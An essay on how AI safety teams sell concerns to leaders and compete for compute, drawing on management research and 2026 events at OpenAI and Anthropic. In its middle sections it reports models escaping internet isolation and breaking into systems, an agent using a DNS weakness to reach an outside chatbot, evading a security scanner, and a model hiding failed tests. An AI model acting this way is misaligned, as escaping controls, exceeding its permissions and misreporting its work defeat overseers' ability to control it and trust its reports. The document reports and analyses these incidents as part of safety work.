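# Issue selling by AI safety teams: competing for leaders' attention and compute

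## What issue selling is, and how AI companies divide attention and compute

Issue selling is what people below the top of an organisation do to direct its leaders' attention to an issue and shape how those leaders understand it. The management scholars Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford set out the standard account in *Selling Issues to Top Management* (1993). For example, a plant manager might try to get head office to worry about a supplier, or a researcher at an AI company might try to get the chief executive to worry about a fault in a new model.

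Companies that build advanced AI, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), employ safety teams to find, measure or reduce harm from their models. Like any group below top management, these teams compete for leaders' time. They also compete for compute, meaning processing capacity on AI chips. Without it, even a team that has the chief executive's sympathy cannot run its experiments. A company can measure compute in chips, chip-hours or money. Many of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and people in the industry often say "GPUs" when they mean compute in general.

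### How an issue becomes strategic

Dutton and Ashford argue that top managers face far more events, trends and complaints than they have time to consider, so most of what happens in an organisation never reaches them as something to decide. In their account, an issue becomes strategic only when top managers believe it affects the organisation's performance, and usually somebody has had to persuade them that it does.

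A correct warning can therefore fail because nobody sells it to leaders. A leader's silence about a risk is also weak evidence of what the leader thinks of it, because the leader may have considered the risk and dismissed it, or nobody may have presented it as something that required a decision.

Dutton and Ashford's issue sellers were middle managers, who are close enough to operations to notice a problem early and close enough to top leaders to raise it. They can supply information or withhold it. They can frame the issue, which means describing it to leaders as a particular kind of problem. They can also mobilise resources, for example by recruiting allies or having staff do the preparatory work for a decision.

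Suppose an evaluator at an AI company finds that a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested. She can report the result to the company's leaders immediately or wait until she has repeated it. She can describe it as a product fault, a legal exposure, or early evidence that a more capable model might deceive its developers. She might also persuade the head of another team to run the same test before she reports it. Each of these choices may change how leaders respond to the same finding.

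In this vocabulary, the evaluator is the seller, and the leader whose attention or resources she wants is the buyer. She makes a business case when she argues that acting on the finding would protect revenue, cut costs, guard the company's reputation or keep it out of legal trouble. Her sponsor is a senior person who argues for her team in leaders' budget meetings.

Dutton and Ashford's article is theoretical. They drew on earlier research on how subordinates influence superiors, how people manage the impressions they make, and how social problems gain public attention, and they offered propositions for others to test. A safety team can use their framework to see which choices it is making, often without noticing, but the article doesn't measure how often any of those choices succeed.

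In *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (1997), William Ocasio argued that what a company does depends on which issues and answers its decision-makers focus on. Their focus depends on the situation they are in, which is shaped by the company's rules, roles, resources and relationships. It also matters which meeting, report or review an issue arrives through. A risk raised in a launch meeting competes with the launch date, while the same risk raised in a budget review competes with other projects for money, and the people in the room may be different. In Ocasio's view, then, the outcome depends on where a seller raises an issue as well as on the leader's opinions.

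### Who sells safety inside an AI company

The sellers in an AI developer include alignment researchers, evaluators and policy staff. Alignment researchers work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Policy staff track laws and the company's own commitments, and are often the first to learn that a planned release could conflict with either.

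Members of AI safety teams differ from the managers in the 1993 article in ways that affect how well the theory applies to them. Many are researchers with no department to back them and little practice in corporate budgeting. But some of the leaders they need to persuade are also researchers and can understand a technical result without having it explained, an advantage that a plant manager reporting to a finance director seldom had.

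The harm that safety teams warn of may also lie in the future. A manager selling a quality problem can bring returned goods and angry letters, but an alignment researcher may have an experiment on today's model and an argument that a later model will do something worse. Dutton and Ashford argue that an issue must seem relevant to performance, which is hard to show when the period over which leaders judge performance may end before the harm would begin.

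Much classic issue selling asks for a decision, such as approving a policy or dropping a supplier. Safety teams ask for decisions too, such as delaying a release or changing a rule, but they also need chips. They use them to test large models, or to train models in order to study how a fault arises, and other teams want the same chips. A leader can agree with a safety team's entire presentation and still not give it more compute, so the team has to win attention and resources separately, sometimes from different people.

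### How OpenAI divides its chips

The clearest public description of who these buyers are comes from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who talked about it in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Matthew Berman that Business Insider reported. The decision has three levels:

1. The most senior executives split the company's compute between research and products. At the time these were the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Fidji Simo, who ran the applications business.
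2. The heads of research divide the research portion among research projects.
3. A small operations team moves the actual chips, taking them from projects that are winding down and handing them to projects that are starting.

Brockman described the process as painful, because people keep arriving with good ideas and a team's productivity depends on the chips it gets.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer and one of the people at the second level, described the process in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), a podcast interview. He said that he and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, review all the research projects every one to two months. They keep about 300 projects in a spreadsheet, try to understand each as well as they can, and rank them. Chen wants the research staff, who numbered about 500, to learn the company's priorities both from what leaders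 tell them and from where the compute goes, so a team can infer from a low allocation that its project ranks low.

These figures illustrate the scarcity of attention that Dutton and Ashford describe. Spending ten minutes on each of 300 projects would take 50 hours, more than a normal working week, and Chen and Pachocki repeat the exercise within two months. Few projects can get much of their time, so their existing beliefs about a line of work must matter a good deal, as must whatever short description accompanies it in the spreadsheet.

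Chen also told Core Memory that people are "very creative" in trying to make backroom deals for GPUs. People therefore seek compute informally as well as through the formal process, which presumably favours those who know the decision-makers well. He said the hardest decisions involve telling a team that its project is one "we just can't fund right now". He defended such refusals as good leadership, saying that staff should know which results advance the research programme and that everything else has to come clearly second.

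Chen and Pachocki can move a safety team inside the research organisation up the ranking, but they cannot give it chips that the top executives have already allocated to products. The operations team may find spare machines when another project ends, but it is unlikely to have the authority to change the company's priorities. A seller who wants a little more capacity this month should probably talk to different people than one who wants a permanently larger budget.

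Chen's account is also somewhat encouraging for long-range work. He said that more compute goes to exploratory research than to training the finished models. His example was reasoning, the technique by which a language model works through a problem before answering, which OpenAI had backed more than two years earlier, when it was an unpopular bet. But reasoning was capability research, meaning work that makes models more powerful rather than safer, and a head of research needs little persuading that such work belongs on the core roadmap.

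The people at the top level have changed since Brockman's interview. By August 2026, Simo had left and Brockman was running day-to-day operations, with Altman still chief executive, according to Parekh's *AI: OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO* (2026). The 2025 description still shows the kinds of decision involved, but a seller who relied on it for names would approach the wrong person.

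Flex compute is extra chip capacity that a team requests between regular budget rounds. OpenAI budgeted quarterly, and its leaders turned down such requests from its alignment researchers. Ring-fenced compute is capacity that leaders reserve for one purpose and cannot reassign in ordinary budgeting, so teams do not compete for it each month. A compute share is the compute a team gets divided by a stated total, which may be the company's whole fleet of chips, its research compute only, or the fleet as it stood on some past date. The choice of total matters because 5% of the whole fleet is more than 5% of research compute, and 5% of last year's fleet may be a small part of this year's.

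### The size of the bill at Anthropic

AI companies long kept private how they divide resources between research and products. Anthropic disclosed part of its own division when it prepared to sell shares to the public. On October 26, 2026, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which describes its business and finances to prospective investors in the United States.

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the six months to June 30, 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That is about 55% of revenue. Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reported that most of this spending went to research and development and that, by estimate, less than a third went to serving customers.

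| Anthropic, six months to June 30, 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.286 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure expense | $8.945 billion |
| Part for research and development | more than half |
| Part for serving customers (estimate) | less than a third, so under $3 billion |
| One per cent of the compute bill | about $89 million |

The split affects whom a safety team competes with for compute. At Anthropic, research and development uses more compute than serving customers, so the nearest rival for a given chip may well be another experiment rather than a paying user. This matches the ranking exercise at OpenAI, where safety projects are listed in the same spreadsheet as every other research project. However, the evidence for the split covers only one company over one half-year, and "research and development" is a broad heading that could include both an alignment experiment and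 a training run for the next commercial model.

Based on the last row of the table, a team asking for one more percentage point of Anthropic's compute would have been asking for roughly $89 million over six months. In many companies a request of that size would go to the board, but at Anthropic it would look small as a percentage.

Forlini (2026) reported Anthropic's spending plans in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted commitments of roughly $800 billion and expected the company to need more. Spending on this scale may not end rationing. Greg Brockman told a conference in June 2026 that the world will not have enough compute to meet demand, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*. He also suggested that if the leading companies' models keep improving at a similar pace, the company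 with the most compute will win. A leader who thinks this way will scrutinize every use of compute, even as the company buys more.

### The price of one more chip for safety

When every chip is busy, giving one to a safety team means taking it from another use. Economists call the value of the best alternative use the opportunity cost. Electricity and machine rental cost the same whoever uses the chip, so leaders argue about the use they would give up.

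For products, that cost can be estimated in dollars. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than five times what it spent on compute to serve customers. That ratio is an average, and an additional chip would earn less if demand were slack. But when customers are waiting for capacity, a product manager can estimate the sales that would be lost by moving chips elsewhere and present that figure to leaders.

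Moving compute to safety work delays other research. If a training run needs 10,000 chips for 30 days, and leaders move 1,000 of those chips to a safety experiment, the run will take a little over 33 days, assuming it slows in proportion. The delay could be longer in practice, because large runs do not always divide neatly, but even three days will draw complaints to the head of research from the team. Such delays matter a great deal to companies that see themselves in a race. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core plan in the filing as recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to speed up the building of better AI, and notes the company's claim that it would lose to rivals without it. On that view, losing a few days of capability research also delays the improvements that would have followed from it.

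The return on the safety experiment is harder to show. Its best result may be preventing a harm to people who never learn they were at risk. That result has no launch date, and no colleague complains at the budget meeting that it is late. So the leader making the decision sees the case for the safety work less clearly than the case against it, even when the safety work is worth more.

OpenAI's latest instructions to staff widen that gap. In December 2026 Brockman told them in a memo that "time-discounted revenue" was now the company's main measure of success, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (2026). Time-discounting means counting a dollar that arrives later as worth less than one that arrives soon. The reported memo gives no rate, but at 30% a year, for example, a dollar two years away counts as 59 cents. Staff are to weigh a project's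 effect on revenue before pursuing it and to plan around six months instead of two years. Most safety research is several steps away from revenue, and Brockman warned against measures such as weekly users because even those need a second step to turn into revenue.

The memo allows for some long-term bets. Constantin gives AI drug development and continued investment in reasoning models as examples, but does not mention safety research. A year earlier, Chen had called chasing the bottom line a trap, because good research makes the money easy to earn. A safety team that had learned to pitch its work to fit Chen's view would now have to consider Brockman's as well.

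Giving chips to safety work sometimes takes little away from other projects, and can even help them. A project that is winding down can lend its chips for a week and lose little. And if poor alignment is holding up a release, compute spent on alignment brings the product forward. Brockman made a similar point in a September 2026 interview, which 卜 summarised for Chinese readers in *OpenAI总裁*. He said that a great deal of compute had gone into safety and alignment work on Astra, a model that OpenAI trained on more than 100,000 GPUs. He also said that safety, alignment and capability have to advance together and are becoming bottlenecks in development. The summary contains no figure for the compute used on safety and alignment, so an outsider cannot tell how much it was, or how many of Astra's other experiments waited for it.

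## Judging whether leaders will listen and when to raise a concern

Before people raise an issue, they usually try to judge whether leaders will listen and how risky it is to speak up. Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford followed their 1993 theory with *Reading the wind* (Dutton, Ashford and colleagues, 1997), which reported two studies of this judgement among middle managers. In the first, managers described what makes a situation favourable or unfavourable for raising a strategic issue. The good signs they named most often were top management's willingness to listen and a supportive culture. The bad signs were fear of negative consequences, downsizing and uncertainty.

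The second study dealt with image risk, the chance that raising an issue will damage the seller's standing. Managers associated image risk with breaking the organisation's norms for raising issues, selling in a politically vulnerable way, and a distant relationship with top management. A researcher who posts a concern in a company-wide channel when colleagues expect her to go to her manager first could lose standing even if she is right.

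In *Out on a Limb*, Ashford and colleagues (1998) studied a issue that carries more personal risk: when women will raise gender-equity concerns at work. They analysed survey responses from more than a thousand female managers using structural equation modelling, which estimates several linked relationships at once. The women's willingness to raise the issue was linked to how favourable they thought their organisation was. The survey cannot show which influenced the other, since a manager who already intends to speak may describe her company more kindly.

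In *Red Light, Green Light*, Dutton, Ashford and colleagues (2002) first collected the cues that female managers look for before raising gender equity, including the organisation's demographic make-up, the qualities of its top managers and how exclusive its culture is. They then varied these cues experimentally. An exclusive culture, in which some people count as insiders and others do not, affected willingness to raise the issue more than any other cue. According to a reader's notes on the article, *Red and green lights in issue selling* (2012), the managers' estimates of their chance of success, the risk to their image and the political support they could expect explained this effect.

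Colleagues may see people who raise AI safety or gender equity as campaigners, and may discount what they say for that reason. But the personal risk may be smaller for safety researchers at an AI company, because raising such concerns is their job, which was not true of most of the women in these studies.

### Signs to check before speaking

Applied to a safety team, the findings suggest several things to check:

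- How leaders treated the last unwelcome finding. It is a good sign if they asked questions or changed a plan, and a bad one if the person who brought it soon lost a project.
- Whether anyone on the team talks to the decision-maker in ordinary weeks. A first conversation that consists of bad news is a hard one.
- How concerns normally reach leaders, whether by memo, review meeting or incident form, and whether the team plans to use that route.
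- Whose plans the concern would upset, and whether that person has already heard it in private.
- Whether the company is cutting staff, reorganising or changing its leaders.
- Who belongs to the group that makes the decision, and whether its members treat safety staff as colleagues or as outside inspectors.

The 2002 experiment suggests giving the last sign extra weight. But the three studies measured only what managers noticed and how willing they were to speak, not whether managers read the signs correctly or whether leaders then acted. A cautious team could follow every sign and still stay quiet about the most serious problem it has found.

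A team that waits for better conditions may also miss its chance to influence a release. Suppose it thinks it has a 20% chance of persuading leaders today and a 50% chance in two months, but there is a 70% chance that the model will ship before then. Waiting gives it only a 15% chance of success in time (0.3 × 0.5), so it should speak now. Waiting would be better only if the chance of an earlier release were below 60%. A failed attempt today might also make a later one less likely to succeed, which would favour waiting, but a team can often reduce that risk by reporting the finding now and making its larger request later.

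### Why prevention is hard to sell in calm periods

A long period without accidents is evidence both that the safety team is doing its job and that there was never much danger. Leaders who control a budget have a reason to prefer the second explanation.

Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, examined a similar problem in companies that tried improvement methods such as lean production and mostly got little from them. In their account, a group's output depends on the hours it works and its capability, meaning how much it produces per hour given its skills, tools and procedures. When results fall short, managers can push people to work harder, which helps immediately, or have them improve their tools and procedures, which takes hours away from production but increases output later.

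People under pressure skip the improvement work. Output rises at once while capability declines slowly, so the shortcut looks like a success. When output later drops, managers tend to blame their staff's effort, because they cannot easily see the link to a decision made months earlier. They then push staff harder, which leaves even less time for improvement. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

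Suppose a research group spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on experiments and four on maintaining its safety tests and monitoring. If it spends all 40 hours on experiments instead, its experimental output initially rises by 11%. If undetected faults then ruin more runs and reduce the value of each hour by 2% a month, monthly output returns to its old level after a little over five months and keeps falling. The group's total output, however, stays ahead of what it would have been with maintenance until about the eleventh month. A leader with a six-month planning horizon, which Brockman told OpenAI's staff to use, would see only the gain.

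A safety team can reduce this problem by recording what it prevents. It can log the actions that a safeguard blocked, or run a new model against last year's safeguards in a closed environment and count the failures. These records give leaders evidence of the team's work in a quarter without incidents. They also help the team find safeguards that may not justify the compute they use, such as one that has blocked nothing in a year.

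### Budget rounds, release decisions and the weeks after an incident

A budget round is the best time to ask for lasting capacity, such as a larger share of chips, more staff or a permanent allowance for monitoring. It is a poor time to object to a launch, because the participants are dividing resources for the months ahead. The team needs a costed plan, a smaller version in case leaders refuse the full one, and a statement of what the company will not learn if they refuse both. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (running of models) that it monitors. A safety team can use such a figure to ask leaders to charge monitoring to each project's own budget, so that it no longer competes with the team's experiments.

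Sellers have less room to influence release decisions because the company has already spent most of the training compute, but they can still affect the date, the safeguards, who gets access and whether the release happens at all. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. Zico Kolter, who chairs that committee, has testified about delayed releases. An evaluator therefore needs to get her results to the advisory group before it makes its recommendation. Those results should be hard to dismiss as a matter of taste, such as a comparison with the previous model or a failure to meet a standard that the company set before anyone knew the score.

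In the weeks after an incident, a seller can change things that are normally fixed, such as how the research systems work, which jobs may run and who has the power to stop them. Chips are also easier to borrow while a training run is on hold. But of OpenAI's two announced training pauses in 2026, one lasted two weeks and the other eleven days, and a team that starts writing its proposal on the day of the incident may finish after training has resumed. The team needs an account of what failed, a test showing whether its proposed safeguard would have caught the failure, and the names of people who can start work the same week.

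Luo, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *How to win the attention of top executives*, offer some support for the idea that leaders respond to issues differently in threatening times. They surveyed 81 pairs of headquarters and subsidiaries in China and found that headquarters gave an issue more attention the more it benefited the organisation. Threats in the environment changed how an issue's characteristics related to attention. Attention also rose with an issue's novelty up to a point and then fell, so a safety team explaining a very unfamiliar risk may do better to begin with the part that leaders already recognise.

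### What followed the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI responded by pausing research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access.

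OpenAI announced further steps on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company said the stricter security had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave priority to safety and alignment work when it began moving jobs into new, more secure environments. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, also reported a shift of resources towards safety.

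So leaders did make sacrifices after the incident that they had not made before it. But the incident was only part of the cause. On August 7 OpenAI had said it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, which it had not yet released. A model at that level can devise and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of such a model, regardless of release plans. OpenAI slowed work on Astra as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, so the slowdown would presumably have happened without the break-in if leaders had followed their own rule.

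The second pause followed a smaller event. On September 20, an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) was training on a search exercise. It used a weakness in DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the job after two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1.

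北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reported that OpenAI considered this event less serious than the earlier ones, yet the company responded about as strongly. The July break-in may have made leaders quicker to pause training, or they may have been more worried because the models had improved. Either way, a team selling a concern in late September did not need to point to a disaster.

During that pause, on September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's safety head, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More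 Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

This is the clearest case of test results stopping a product. But OpenAI was in the middle of a pause, and the same scores might not have been enough at a calmer time. OpenAI also gave up less by withholding the model than it might have, because it had other new products to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

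Some of the changes became standing rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Frontier training now runs without internet access, and a central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, as 日本時事新聞 reported. A safety team that had timed the September response at two and a half hours would have had a strong argument for such a system, whether or not anyone at OpenAI made that argument.

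Anthropic also changed course after incidents. Over the summer it reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its hacking evaluations and found three cases in which its models had escaped a test environment and reached real systems. 北京商报 reported that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training. In October, after reporting that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The reassignment stands out because a safety team would have little hope of getting 150 product engineers in a normal quarter.

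Not every incident has this effect. In September OpenAI disclosed six further cases of misbehaviour by its models, the earliest from the previous October. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that models had uploaded data to public file-hosting services in October and again in January without asking the user. These look like near misses that a safety team could have used as evidence months before the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI made them public only after it.

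Leaders' attention may not last. Brockman's memo on revenue came about two months after the second pause ended. The November rules were still in place then, and a team that had secured a rule in September was better off than one that had gained only leaders' sympathy.

### Who pressed for the changes

The companies have published far more about what they changed than about who asked for it.

| Change | Reason or trigger | Who is known to have pressed for it |
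|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause and slower work on Astra | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible Critical rating | No named person; an existing rule covered Astra |
| OpenAI's pause from September 20 to October 1 | An agent reached an outside chatbot | No named employee; lawmakers and outside experts wanted slower development |
| OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on alignment tests | Researchers, without names |
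| OpenAI's November review rules | Mainly the July break-in | No named person |
| Anthropic's October suspension of live internet access | Unintended actions on real websites | No named person |

The shelved release comes closest to a visible act of issue selling. OpenAI dropped the launch after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), citing a Wall Street Journal report. Jain explained the decision publicly, but this does not show that she proposed it or that anyone senior opposed it.

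*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that lawmakers and technical experts were also urging AI companies to slow down, and that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown too. An OpenAI policy statement noted that Jakub Pachocki, who helps rank the company's research projects, had written that the rapid rise of machine intelligence calls for "extreme caution". Safety teams had less persuading to do if their leaders already thought this way.

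Outsiders don't know which proposals safety staff made before July, which ones leaders refused, or which ones they adopted afterwards. The 2026 changes are therefore good evidence that leaders act after incidents, but much weaker evidence that skilled selling made them act.

OpenAI has since made it easier to raise concerns about model misbehaviour. Since September any employee may flag a suspected case for review and possible publication, and an employee who is overruled can take the matter to senior leaders, according to Fried and Sabin. When staff disagree about publishing a case, the Safety Advisory Group decides, 日本時事新聞 reported in November. In the 1997 study's terms, a formal route like this should lower image risk, because a person who uses it is following the company's norms. However, it covers only incidents that have already occurred, so a researcher could not use it to raise a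 concern about next year's model.

### Harms that have not happened yet

That gap points to the general objection that selling issues after incidents favours harms that have already occurred. Leaders who have just dealt with a break-in will readily fund work to prevent another, but no incident prompts them to do the same for a harm without precedent. OpenAI's practice gives this objection some support. In July it described how a model working on long tasks had deliberately got around a security scanner. The company said it had paused internal use of the model and built new evaluations from incidents of this kind. Such tests are useful, but they check for failures that somebody has already seen.

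Leaders can also respond more narrowly than the safety team wants. Fried and Sabin reported that many security experts said basic cyber controls would have prevented many of the 2026 incidents. A leader who accepts that diagnosis will buy better network security, which is useful but does little about a future model that hides its aims from its developers, the problem that worries many alignment researchers most. The diagnosis from Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, leaves room for alignment work because he blamed both weak controls and models that had improved faster than the company expected.

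An incident determines when leaders listen, but a team with a proposal ready can use the occasion to ask for more than a repair. OpenAI's August changes did more than close the hole that its models had used. The company also began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and to apply its main alignment techniques at more stages. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case, as used in aviation and nuclear power, is an evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable. It has to address harms that nobody has yet seen, so requiring one covers more risks than banning internet access does.

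It is not public whether OpenAI's staff had drafted these measures before July, so the measures are consistent with the reply but don't prove it. The rule on Critical capabilities is better evidence. OpenAI had adopted it by April 2025, more than a year before it slowed Astra, and it applied to what the model might be able to do, even if no one had been harmed. A safety team worried about deception in later models could draft a similar rule during a quiet quarter, with a test, a threshold and a required response. After the next incident, the team could propose the rule to leaders along with the urgent fix.

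## Choosing a frame: product quality, legal risk, reputation, mission or morality

A safety team that raises an issue has to tell leaders what kind of problem it is. This frame affects which leader takes charge, what evidence that leader will accept and what remedy seems to follow. If the team calls a model's fault a legal risk, the issue goes to the company's chief lawyer, who will ask what the company promised its customers and may conclude that a new contract clause is enough. The head of research would be more likely to ask for an experiment. The frame also largely determines which meeting the issue reaches, so William Ocasio's point about meetings applies here too.

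### Threats and opportunities

*Categorizing Strategic Issues* (1987), by Jane Dutton and Susan Jackson, sets out the best-known theory of issue labels. It argues that leaders make sense of an ambiguous development by putting it in a familiar category, which then shapes what they expect. Leaders who see an opportunity expect a gain and believe they have a good deal of control, while those who see a threat expect a loss and feel they have less control. The label may also change how much information executives process and how involved they are in the decision. Ashmos, Duchon and Bodensteiner set out to study these effects in *Linking Issue Labels And Managerial Actions*.

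Many safety findings could be presented as either a threat or an opportunity. A coding model that misreports its own results threatens customers' trust, but fixing the problem would give the company a chance to sell the first coding model whose reports customers can believe.

*Strategic Issues*, a systematic review of 77 papers, found the labels "threat" and "opportunity" in 38 of the 66 papers published after the 1987 article. One of these, a 1988 study by Jackson and Dutton, found a "threat bias": managers were more sensitive to information suggesting a threat than to information suggesting an opportunity. A later study of what companies did, *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities*, found that threats had the effects that theory predicted, but opportunities did not.

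These results seem to favour presenting a safety finding as a threat. But Susan Ashford and James Detert advise managers to present an idea as a positive opportunity, according to the University of Michigan's *Seven steps to selling your idea to the boss*. The two positions may be compatible, because a threat may be better at getting a leader's attention, while an opportunity gives the leader something to approve.

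The labels "threat" and "opportunity" may also matter less than this literature suggests. When Smith asked managers to define problems in their own words, they used "opportunity" seven times in 1,376 definitions and never used "threat". *Strategic Issues* notes that in many studies researchers gave participants the two labels, so the effects may partly reflect the study design.

Another approach is to frame an issue by how urgent it is and how feasible it is to resolve. In *Toward an integrative cartography of two strategic issue diagnosis frameworks*, Julian and Ofori‐Dankwa (2008) treat judgements of urgency and feasibility as more deliberate, and judgements of threat and opportunity as more automatic and emotional. They found that urgency and feasibility better predicted how organisations responded than threat and opportunity did. A safety team using this approach would explain what will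 get worse if leaders wait, and ask for a piece of work with a clear end.

### One finding, five requests

Suppose an AI company sells a model that writes software. Its safety team finds that when a test fails late in a long job, the model sometimes leaves the failure out of its report and tells the user everything works. This happens in 3% of jobs with a failed test.

The team doesn't know why. Training may have rewarded reports of success whether or not they were true. Or the model may have learned to hide failures specifically where nobody is likely to check, which would worry the team more. To find out, the team wants to retrain copies of the model with different rewards. It asks for 2,000 chips for six weeks, enough for 12 training runs if each needs 1,000 chips for a week. That is about 2 million chip-hours, or $5 million at an assumed $2.50 an hour.

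If the team treats the fault as a product quality problem, it writes to the head of the coding product: "In 3 of every 100 jobs with a failed test, our model reports to the customer that broken code works. We want 2,000 chips for six weeks to find the cause and fix it in the next version." She will ask how many customers have noticed, whether any have left and whether rival models do the same. She will also look for the simplest repair, probably a small program that checks the model's report against the test log. Once customers stop seeing false reports, she has little reason to give the team chips to find the cause.

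The chief lawyer would get a different memo: "We advertise a model that tests its own work, and we know that some of its reports are false. We need 2,000 chips for six weeks to find out how many and why." He would want the contracts and advertisements, a list of customers who relied on false reports, and a record of when the company found out. He would care more about how many reports are false than why, and counting them takes far fewer chips than retraining. He might also restrict who can read the results, which would make it harder for the team to recruit allies.

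For the head of communications, the team stresses the risk of public exposure: "Any outside researcher with an account could find this within a month. We need 2,000 chips for six weeks to explain it and show a fix before that happens." She will ask how easily an outsider could reproduce the fault and how bad the headline would be. The team may get chips fastest with this request, because the deadline is close. But her interest will fade if the month passes without a story.

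A request framed around the mission goes to the chief scientist or the chief executive: "We exist to build advanced AI that people can trust. This model hides failed tests, and we don't know what in its training caused that. A later model that does our own research could hide something worse. We should be able to find the cause with twelve training runs." The chief scientist will want to know whether the runs can distinguish between the possible explanations, and whether the fault grows as models get larger. Under the mission frame, finding the cause is the remedy, but the request still has to outrank other research projects, so he might approve half the chips and review the results after three weeks.

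A team can make a moral request to any leader: "People rely on these reports, and we know that some are false. We owe them the truth and a model that reports truthfully. Please give us 2,000 chips for six weeks to find out why ours doesn't." The leader will ask who could be hurt and how badly. But the duty to tell the truth first requires warning users, and perhaps withdrawing the feature. Neither step needs chips, so a leader could accept the whole argument and grant no compute.

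| Frame | Likely decision-maker | Proof demanded | Likely remedy | Possible grant | Share of request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product quality | Head of product | Complaints, lost customers, rivals' results | A checking program | 600 chips for 2 weeks | 10% |
| Legal risk | Chief lawyer | Contracts, advertisements, affected customers | A count of cases and a notice | 200 chips for 3 weeks | 5% |
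| Reputation | Head of communications | Ease of discovery by outsiders | A quick, demonstrable fix | 1,500 chips for 1 week | 13% |
| Mission | Chief scientist or chief executive | An experiment that separates the explanations | Research into the cause | 1,000 chips for 6 weeks | 50% |
| Morality | Any senior leader | Harm to users | A warning or withdrawal | None | 0% |

The grants are guesses, but they follow from the remedies. Leaders approve resources for what will solve the problem as they understand it, so the team should choose its frame based on the remedy it wants. The product frame is probably best for stopping the false reports this month, but if the team wants to learn why the model produces them, that frame may get quick approval and too few chips.

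The team can also split the request, asking the product head for the checking program now and the chief scientist for the training runs. The facts have to be the same in both memos, though, because leaders talk to one another. A team that calls the fault rare in one memo and widespread in the other will lose credibility with both leaders.

### What studies find about economic and moral arguments

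Employees tend to avoid moral language when they try to influence management, as Mayer (2016) noted in slides about this research. They usually assume that leaders want a business case.

Schifeling and Etzion (2024), in *The business case for sustainability*, argue that a business case is neither sufficient nor necessary for companies to act. In 2009 the consultancy McKinsey identified $1.2 trillion of profitable energy-saving reforms that nobody had yet made, which suggests that profit alone is not enough to persuade companies. A business case isn't always necessary either, because most organisations have several goals, and people inside them sometimes win support for unprofitable activities.

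*Individual Environmental Initiative* (Andersson and Bateman, 2000) compares successful and failed attempts to get American companies to act on environmental issues, using survey and interview data from 132 self-selected "champions" who had made such attempts. Successful champions watched environmental developments more closely, framed and presented issues in particular ways, and used several tactics to influence people. Andersson and Bateman reported that some of these behaviours worked only in companies that already had a strong environmental outlook. A safety team should therefore be careful about copying a pitch that succeeded at an AI company with a stronger safety culture.

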